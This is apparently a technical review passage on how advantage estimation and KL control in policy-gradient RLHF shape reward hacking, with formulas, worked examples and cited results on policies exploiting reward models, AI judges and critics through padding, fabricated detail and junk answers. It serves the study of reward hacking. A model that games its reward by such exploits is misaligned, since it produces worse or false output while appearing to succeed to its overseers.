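# How advantage estimation and KL control affect reward hacking in policy-gradient RLHF

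## Learned rewards, policy updates and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where most people can tell which of two answers is better, but nobody can write down a rule for a good one. Developers collect these comparisons and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. This score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, the quality of the answer, which is never measured during training. Because the reward model is fitted to a finite number of comparisons, it scores some answers wrongly, and training on its scores can pass these errors on to the language model.

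### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard version of the procedure, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models from GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings. Finally, on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), changed the language model's weights to raise the scores. PPO training starts from the fine-tuned model produced in the first step, and a frozen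 copy of that model, called the reference model, lets developers measure how far the trained model has drifted.

A ranking holds no scores, so getting numbers out of it takes a statistical model. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, given prompt $x$, depend only on the difference between their rewards:

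$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of 0.8 gives 69%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model $r_\phi$ is typically a language model with a single number as its output in place of next-word probabilities. Its training minimises the loss that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had already used for summaries of Reddit posts:

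$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This loss depends only on differences between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, points out that comparison data can therefore identify only relative rewards. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 1.3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

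Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labellers and tested them on others. The models predicted the held-out labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so on average the models were close to as accurate as such data allow. But average accuracy doesn't reveal errors that all point the same way. Stiennon and colleagues found such a bias, towards length, when they had labellers make small edits that improved a summary. When the edits also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6% of the time. A consistent bias like this pushes the policy in the same direction over many updates, while random errors partly cancel.

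### From a reward to an update

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one after another. The goal is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\phi(x,y)]$. The weights affect this expectation only through the probabilities, and since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, its gradient is

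$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives most of the algorithms in use from it. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to go in that direction. In practice, one samples responses, scores them, multiplies each response's gradient term by its reward, averages the results and takes a small step.

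Used raw, this estimate is very noisy. If all the rewards happen to be positive, every sampled response gets a push upwards, with better ones merely getting a bigger push, and a mediocre response can gain simply because the sample contained it. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$, the reward one expects for that prompt. As long as the baseline does not depend on the response in question, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

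$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] &= b(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} \\
&= b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so pushing every response up by the same amount has no effect. The baseline doesn't change the update averaged over infinitely many samples, but in any one batch it determines which responses become more likely and which become less likely.

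What remains after the subtraction is the advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than expected:

$$A(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - V(x), \qquad V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y')\big]$$

Nobody knows $V(x)$ exactly. PPO estimates it with a learned value function, the critic, while newer methods such as RLOO and GRPO use the scores of several responses to the same prompt. The sign of the advantage matters more than anything else about it. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what one small step of size $\eta$ does to the response that caused it:

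$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\, \big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \big\rVert^2$$

The squared norm cannot be negative, so a positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. This holds for one response in isolation, but all responses share the same weights, so an update for one also changes the probabilities of the others. The formula is therefore best treated as a first approximation.

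Most RLHF adds one more term, which charges the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the trained model's own responses. It is called the reverse KL divergence because the average is over the trained model's responses rather than the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much drift from the reference model reduces the score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the trained model produces about 150 times as often as the reference model does (a log ratio of 5) loses 0.5 from its score. With $\beta = 0$, there is no penalty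 for drift. The best policy has a closed formula, and it moves back towards the reference model as $\beta$ grows. The penalty has no effect on the first update because the two models are still identical.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. The penalty does not depend on whether a score is wrong, so a real improvement and an exploit receive the same penalty if they are equally far from the reference model.

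### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not raise the true reward, or that lowers it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if moving from some policy to another raises expected proxy reward and lowers expected true reward. They prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two order all policies identically or one of them is constant, so any realistic reward model is hackable. The theorem establishes only that such a move exists, because Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that training takes. Advantage estimates and KL penalties affect whether a particular training run makes that move, and how soon.

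*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives another, stricter definition, under which hacking occurs only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy training started from. Suppose a model's true reward rises from 0 to 1 during training and then falls to 0.6 while its proxy reward keeps rising. By this definition no hacking has occurred, because true reward is still above its starting level, even though the last part of training did harm. Over-optimisation is the term for the point after which proxy reward rises while true reward falls, which in this example is when true reward reaches 1.

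Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges. They trained summarisation policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. This evidence is about as direct as one could want, but it covers one task and an early reward model, and paying people to grade every checkpoint of every run soon becomes impractical.

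### The gold-reward-model set-up

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human ratings by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. In their runs the gold score rose and then fell, as the human ratings had, and using a gold model instead of people let them plot the whole curve.

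Much later work uses this design, so its limits matter. The gold model's scores are correct by definition, so if it shares a weakness with the proxy, such as a bias toward long answers, a policy that exploits the weakness scores well on both. The gold model's labels are also much less noisy than human labels because they are always consistent. The design measures how a policy exploits differences between two reward models, and applying the results to human preferences requires assuming that a policy exploits differences between a reward model and people in a similar way.

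Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a set-up closer to current practice. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons, with some versions adding random noise to the labels. They find that when data is the limiting factor, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, this means that going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by about a tenth. They optimised by keeping the top-scoring response from many samples, or by reweighting responses according to proxy reward, without policy-gradient steps. Their result therefore concerns how data affects the quality of the reward, but because more comparisons improve it only slowly, it also gives a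 reason to study the policy update.

### Four responses to one prompt

A small example shows how a reward error affects the policy's weights. A model writes four summaries of a letter, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.3. The first three scores are accurate. The fourth summary is a hack, long and padded with confident detail that is not in the letter, and its true reward is 0.1. With the mean proxy reward of 0.6 as the baseline, the advantages are −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 and +0.7, so only the hack has a positive advantage.

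Suppose these four responses are the only possible ones, each starts with a probability of 25%, and the model has one adjustable parameter (a logit) for each. The gradient for each logit is then the response's probability times its advantage, and a step of size 1 gives the following update.

| Response | Proxy reward | True reward | Advantage | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 22.5% |
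| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 23.6% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 24.2% |
| 4 (hack) | 1.3 | 0.1 | +0.7 | 29.6% |

Expected proxy reward rises from 0.60 to 0.65, while expected true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.29. With no KL penalty, repeating the step moves the hack's probability towards 100%, the proxy reward towards 1.3 and the true reward towards 0.1. The reward model misjudged only one response, but the inflated score also raised the baseline, so the second and third summaries lost probability even though their true rewards were above the true average of 0.3.

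### Other rewards, and what they have in common

Much recent evidence about reward hacking comes from training on rewards built without human preference data. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort reward sources into three families. A human-preference reward model reduces many people's varied judgements to one number, and a policy can exploit surface features that correlated with approval, such as tone, formatting and length. An AI judge, a language model instructed to grade answers, has its own blind spots. A rule, such as a unit test or a check of the final answer to a maths problem, is hard to exploit through surface features but evaluates only the outcome, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a proof.

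Language-model judges can fail in crude ways. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced the answer check on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a small language model that graded correctness from 1 to 5. Although the judge was given the correct answer, its scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the trained model ended up writing unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags.

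Such settings are useful for studying reward hacking because a hidden answer check easily measures the true reward, without a gold model. They also differ from RLHF in a way that directly affects advantages. Checks and many judges return only 0 or 1, so all the responses to a prompt may get the same score, or one may differ from all the others, whereas preference scores are continuous and rarely tie. A result about advantages in one setting is a reason to expect a similar result in the other, but not proof of one.

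With that caution, the clearest sign that a reward's flaws do not determine the outcome on their own comes from experiments with AI judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems using GRPO, with no KL penalty and an AI judge as the only reward. They had first fine-tuned the model to occasionally produce junk answers that judges are known to accept, such as a lone opening brace. They then ran 12 pairs of training runs, each pair using the same judge and starting model and differing only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the model learned to exploit the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Scarcity of junk on the easy problems does not explain this, because some junk patterns there were on course to produce up to 9.4 rewarded responses per training step and still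 never spread, while patterns on hard problems spread from as few as 1.9.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the advantage. On a hard problem, a junk response that the judge accepts is often the only one in its group to earn any reward, and it received about 2.6 times the advantage it got on an easy problem. Difficulty also changes how many correct answers compete with the junk, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the advantage formula. Still, both sides of each pair used the same flawed judge, and only one went wrong. The same faulty reward can do more or less damage depending on how training turns it into an update. The remaining question is which ways of estimating the advantage and keeping the model near its reference reduce that damage.

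## Estimating advantages with a learned value function

PPO's critic is a language model that takes the prompt and an unfinished response and predicts the reward still to come. Because the critic makes a prediction at every token, PPO can give each token its own advantage, whereas a single baseline per prompt gives every token in a response the same advantage. Using a critic requires a fourth large model, as Lambert notes, in addition to the policy, the reward model and the reference model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the extra memory at 112 gigabytes for a policy with 7 billion parameters.

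### From one score to an advantage for every token

Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of the response, $y_t$ the token that the model picks next, and $T$ the number of tokens, so that $t$ runs from 0 to $T-1$. Each step then has its own reward:

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t = T-1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

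Each token's reward includes an immediate penalty for departing from the reference model. The reward model scores only complete responses, so its score is added at the last token. RLHF normally applies no discount to later rewards, so the total reward is the score minus the KL penalty for the whole response. The critic is trained by regression, which moves its prediction $V(s_t)$ towards the total reward actually received from step $t$ onward.

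The temporal-difference (TD) error compares the predictions before and after a token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_T) = 0$$

If the critic predicts 0.6 before a token and 0.8 after it, and the token's KL cost is 0.01, the TD error is 0.19. With a perfect critic this would already be the token's advantage. With an imperfect one it makes sense to wait $n$ steps, count the rewards that actually arrived, and use the critic only for the remainder:

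$$\hat A_t^{(n)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+n-1} + V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\delta_{t+l}$$

The predictions in between cancel, which leaves a plain sum of TD errors. A small $n$ leans on the critic, while a large $n$ leans on observed reward, which carries the randomness of every later token. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) averages over all $n$ with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$, counting the TD errors after the end of the response as zero. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $n > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$, so the average is

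$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda=0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, so the advantage of every token except the last depends only on two critic predictions and the KL penalty. At $\lambda=1$ the sum reduces to the observed reward from step $t$ onwards minus $V(s_t)$, and the critic serves only as a baseline. Every $\lambda$ below 1 uses the critic's predictions in place of reward that has not yet arrived, which is called bootstrapping.

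### How much of the score reaches an early token

Take a token $N$ steps before the last one and leave the KL costs aside. Collecting terms in the GAE sum gives

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^N r_\phi(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{N}\lambda^{l-1}V(s_{t+l}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward model's score has weight $\lambda^N$, and the critic's later predictions share the remaining $1-\lambda^N$.

| λ | Weight of the score, 20 steps before the end | 100 steps before | 500 steps before |
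|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With λ at the common setting of 0.95, the final score has a direct weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, in the return estimate for a token 100 steps before the end. The critic's predictions make up the other 99.4%, mostly those over the next 20 tokens. The score also affects early tokens indirectly because the critic is trained on it, but this influence depends on how well the critic has learned to predict the score. The token's own KL penalty enters at full weight.

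This changes which tokens a reward error reinforces. In the earlier example, the reward model scored a padded summary at 1.3 when the expected score was 0.6. If the critic predicts 0.6 at every token, then at $\lambda=1$ every token gets an advantage of +0.7. At $\lambda=0.95$ the last token gets +0.7, a token 20 steps earlier gets +0.25, and a token 100 steps earlier gets +0.004, so at first the error reinforces little more than the ending. Later the critic learns that padding precedes high scores. Its prediction might then jump from 0.6 to 1.2 where the padding begins, which would give the token that starts the padding an advantage of at least 0.6. Because the critic predicts proxy reward, a more accurate critic identifies the tokens that start an exploit more precisely. This follows from the formula rather than from experiments, but it is a reason not to expect a better critic to reduce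 reward hacking.

### What a wrong critic does to the update

Write $e(s)$ for the critic's error at state $s$. The formula above turns it into an error in the advantage:

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{N}\lambda^{l-1}e(s_{t+l}) - e(s_t)$$

The critic's error at the current state, $e(s_t)$, doesn't bias the policy gradient, because it is fixed before the model picks the token and so cancels on average like any other baseline. Errors at later states don't cancel, because those states depend on the token. They push the policy towards text whose value the critic overestimates. These errors vanish only at $\lambda=1$, where an inaccurate critic adds noise but no bias.

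Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) claim in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that any value function can be used in the GAE sum without biasing the policy gradient. But their derivation removes only the subtracted $V(s_t)$ and leaves the critic's later predictions in the returns. The claim therefore holds at $\lambda=1$ but not in the range they recommend, from 0.95 to just under 1.

With $\lambda$ below 1, the policy has two imperfect predictors to exploit, the reward model and the critic. Ordinary PPO limits exploitation of the critic by continuing to train it on real returns. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) removed this correction. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems with PPO, froze the critic, and then used its prediction at the end of each response as the only reward, with no KL penalty. The critic was good by the usual standard,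 ranking correct responses above incorrect ones about 96% of the time. But among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, it scored longer ones lower (a correlation of −0.43). The policy shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps and stopped reasoning.

When Li and colleagues corrected for length but kept the score continuous, accuracy on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with real answer checks, and then fell. This rise and fall is the usual pattern when a policy over-optimises a proxy reward, which here was the critic's score. Converting the corrected score to pass or fail removed the incentive to keep raising it, and training stayed stable. Using a frozen critic as the whole reward is a much harsher test than using a live one to distribute a reward that comes from elsewhere, so the 73% figure is not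 an estimate of what happens in normal PPO.

### How accurate critics are in practice

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared critics' value estimates with close approximations of the true values. They trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They estimated the true value of an intermediate reasoning step by having the policy finish the solution 256 times from that point and counting how many attempts reached the correct answer.

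For the 7-billion-parameter model on the harder problem set, the share of critic predictions within 0.05 of this value rose from a low level to 65% over training. The critic also often gave high values to hopeless states and low values to promising ones. When five possible next steps were sampled from the same point, the critic gave the best one the highest value barely more often than chance (one in five) for most of training. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because openings resemble one another and later steps vary more.

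The same critics scored well, between 0.7 and 0.9, on the standard diagnostic, explained variance, which measures how much of the variation in returns the predictions account for. A critic can score this high largely by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help identify the good steps within a solution. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls this pattern value flattening, where predictions differ between responses but don't follow changes in value within a response. Li and colleagues found something similar early in a response. After 256 tokens, their critic separated eventual successes from failures very well across problems, but ranked different attempts at the same problem almost at random. By 4,096 tokens, it ranked pairs of attempts at the same problem correctly about 84% of the time.

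VinePPO, the fix Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, drops the learned critic but still computes an advantage for each reasoning step. The current policy samples nine continuations from each step, and their average reward is the step's estimated value. All tokens in a step share one advantage, the change in estimated value from the start of the step to its end. The value estimates are noisy but unbiased, and 70–90% of them fell within 0.05 of the value estimated from 256 samples.

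The PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, so comparing them isolates the effect of the quality of those estimates. Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update with the small model and twice as long with the large one. With the small model, VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time, using 9 times fewer updates. With the large model, it took about two thirds of the time and 2.8 times fewer updates. The advantage estimates were evidently limiting PPO's performance, at least on maths with a reliable reward.

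### Where the critic starts and how it keeps up

Implementation studies of PPO for RLHF from 2023 and 2024 described two practices that Yuan and colleagues later identified as harmful for long reasoning. Developers set $\lambda$ to 0.95, a value taken from robot simulations and Atari games, and initialized the critic as a copy of the reward model. Although both models turn text into a number, a reward model learns to score only finished responses, and it tends to score a fragment lower the less complete it is. When used as a critic, it therefore predicts low values early in a response and higher ones later, whatever the text.

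Suppose the value function's prediction rises by 0.002 with every token and ends at exactly the score the response receives. Each token except the last then has a TD error of +0.002, even though it did not improve the response. At $\lambda=0.95$ the weights in the GAE sum add up to 20, so a token far from the end gets an advantage of +0.04. Tokens near the end get a smaller advantage because their sums have fewer terms. Yuan and colleagues measured such a rise in their runs, with the largest advantages on the earliest tokens, and argue that it led the model to write shorter responses. Response length collapsed soon after training began, and accuracy fell with it.

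The reward in these runs came from a rule that checked only the final answer, so a reward bias toward short responses cannot explain the collapse. Someone who saw the same collapse in preference-based RLHF could easily blame the reward model for an error that came from the advantage estimator.

VC-PPO, the fix from Yuan and colleagues, has two parts. The first, value pretraining, freezes the policy, samples responses from it, and trains the critic on their actual returns before any policy updates. This removed the slope and the collapse in length, which is better evidence for their explanation than the correlation alone. The second, decoupled $\lambda$, trains the critic on full returns ($\lambda=1$) and uses a separate $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. Yuan and colleagues tested VC-PPO on AIME problems with a 32-billion-parameter model and no KL penalty. The results below are for responses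 limited to a context of about 8,000 tokens.

| Training method | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, critic copied from the reward model | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO, no critic | – | 35.8% |

The paper's headline gain, from 5.6 to 49.0, compares this PPO run with a VC-PPO run that had twice the context. With equal context, the gain is still large, from 5.6 to 41.9. More critic pretraining was not always better. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150, and Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting.

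*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from much the same ByteDance team, makes $\lambda$ depend on response length. It sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens, with $\alpha=0.05$, which gives 0.95 at 400 tokens and 0.998 at 10,000. The GAE weights, which sum to 20 tokens at a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, now sum to 5% of the response length. The start of a long response still gets almost none of the final reward directly, because $\lambda^l$ stays near $e^{-20}$, so the critic matters as much as before.

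The ablations fit this. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 45 with a fixed $\lambda$, 33 without decoupling, 11 without value pretraining and 5 for plain PPO.

A critic that is accurate at first can become outdated because it learns from responses sampled from earlier versions of the policy. If a new exploit raises the average score from 0.6 to 1.0 but the critic still predicts 0.6, then at $\lambda=1$ a response that scores 0.8 gets an advantage of +0.2 instead of −0.2. The expected update is the same as with an accurate critic, but an update from a finite batch can reinforce below-average responses like this one. With bootstrapping, the outdated predictions also bias the expected update.

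The usual countermeasure is to give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy. The plain PPO baseline in *VAPO* uses twice the policy's rate, and Li and colleagues used ten times. They also trained the critic alone for the first 30 steps, because its output layer started from random weights and explained variance began at −32, meaning that its errors varied 33 times as much as the returns themselves. In their experience, though, the policy update causes most of the instability that people blame on critics. When they took 2 to 16 gradient steps per batch, the randomness of the policy's output either collapsed or drifted upwards, whereas training with one step per batch ran stably for hundreds of steps.

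### Whether RLHF needs a critic at all

Before these repairs appeared, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued for removing the critic. Bootstrapping reduces noise but adds some bias, which is worthwhile when a policy starts from random weights and its returns vary widely. A fine-tuned language model starts out competent and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so there is less noise to remove. And since the reward model scores only whole responses, Ahmadian and colleagues see no point in estimating the value of partial ones, so they treat the entire response as a single action.

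A learned critic seems to help in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) compared PPO's critic with critic-free baselines on classical control tasks, and PPO with the critic did clearly better on all of them except CartPole, a simple pole-balancing problem.

In RLHF, Ahmadian and colleagues varied $\lambda$ in PPO on a dialogue dataset and found that reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ went from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They then compared whole methods by having GPT-4 judge each model's answers against reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

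| Method | Source of the baseline | Reddit summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | critic, with bootstrapping | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | critic, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | running average of rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | mean of the other responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The vanilla policy gradient still has a learned critic, although these numbers are often taken as a case against critics. It removes PPO's bootstrapping and clipping of large updates, and scores between 2.8 and 20.3 points higher. Replacing the learned baseline with a running average then adds only 0.3 to 3.0 points. Clipping made little difference when Ahmadian and colleagues removed it separately, so bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic is more likely to explain PPO's lower scores. RLOO improves the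 results further, but it also uses extra responses for each prompt.

The PPO baseline also seems to have trained poorly. On the dialogue data with Llama, its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO. This may be the length collapse that Yuan and colleagues diagnosed a year later. If so, a pretrained critic would have narrowed the gap.

Setting $\lambda=1$ for the policy gave the best results in *Back to Basics* and the worst in VC-PPO. VC-PPO's responses were longer by a factor of a hundred or more, and only VC-PPO had a pretrained critic. Both differences favour some bootstrapping in VC-PPO, because long responses make full returns noisier and a better critic adds less bias.

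Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO under the same policy objective in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models and the rest on control tasks. PPO generally performed better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often overtook PPO that bootstrapped heavily and matched PPO that bootstrapped lightly, though it needed bigger batches to do so on longer and more complex tasks. This is roughly what the GAE formula predicts, because a larger batch averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias.

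The stronger results for critics on long reasoning are also open to doubt. *VAPO* beat DAPO, a critic-free relative of GRPO, by 60 to 50 on AIME 2024, but it also added a loss term that imitates correct answers, which accounted for about 6 of those points in its own ablation.

This evidence does not establish how a critic affects reward hacking. The language-model experiments that favour critics mostly use rewards based on checking answers, where the proxy reward nearly matches the true reward, and Yuan and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero for that reason. Ahmadian and colleagues used learned reward models, but they say they did not study over-optimisation, and they evaluated each method at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward.

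No known experiment compares PPO with a critic-free method on gold reward at equal KL divergence. The closest evidence is from VinePPO, which used better value estimates and reached higher test accuracy than PPO for a limited KL divergence from the reference model. With a flawed reward model, this efficiency could help or hurt, because the policy would make more real improvement per unit of KL divergence but might also exploit the reward model more. The gold-model set-up of Gao and colleagues could separate these effects if someone ran PPO at several values of $\lambda$, along with RLOO, against the same proxy reward model and plotted gold reward against KL divergence.

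## Estimating advantages from several responses to one prompt

Critic-free methods sample several responses to the same prompt and use their scores to estimate the baseline. Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* that RLHF systems used to train on one response per prompt in each batch. Sampling several requires more generation but removes the critic and its errors. Each response gets a single advantage, which applies to all its tokens.

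### The formulas

Let $r_1,\dots,r_G$ be the proxy rewards of $G$ responses to one prompt, $\bar r$ their mean and $\sigma_G$ their standard deviation. The group-based estimators are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{RLOO:}\quad & \hat A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\\
\text{Dr. GRPO:}\quad & \hat A_i = r_i - \bar r\\
\text{GRPO:}\quad & \hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_G}
\end{aligned}$$

RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model, compares each reward with the average of the whole group and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which removes this division and GRPO's division by response length.

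The four summaries from the earlier example have a mean score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.418.

| Response | Proxy reward | Dr. GRPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.53 | −0.96 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| 4 (hack) | 1.3 | +0.70 | +0.93 | +1.67 |

The last three columns are multiples of one another, and this holds for any group. The other responses' rewards add up to $G\bar r - r_i$, so the RLOO advantage is

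$$r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

All three advantages are therefore $r_i-\bar r$ times a factor: $G/(G-1)$ for RLOO, 1 for Dr. GRPO and $1/\sigma_G$ for GRPO. As long as the rewards are not all equal, each factor is positive and the same for every response in the group. Switching between the formulas therefore can't change which responses have positive advantages, or how large the advantages are relative to one another. For example, the hack's advantage is 1.75 times the size of the first summary's negative advantage under all three.

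The formulas do change how much one prompt counts relative to another. Suppose the responses to a second prompt score 0.56, 0.58, 0.59 and 0.67, which is the same pattern as the first prompt's scores with a tenth of the spread. RLOO and Dr. GRPO give these responses a tenth of the first prompt's advantages, while GRPO gives them the same advantages, so a small difference in scores moves the policy as much as a large one.

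Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, take the baseline from the whole training batch instead. Their basic method samples one response per prompt, subtracts the KL cost of the remaining tokens from its score, and normalises the result over the batch:

$$u_t = r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid s_k)},\qquad \hat A_t=\frac{u_t-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(u)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(u)}$$

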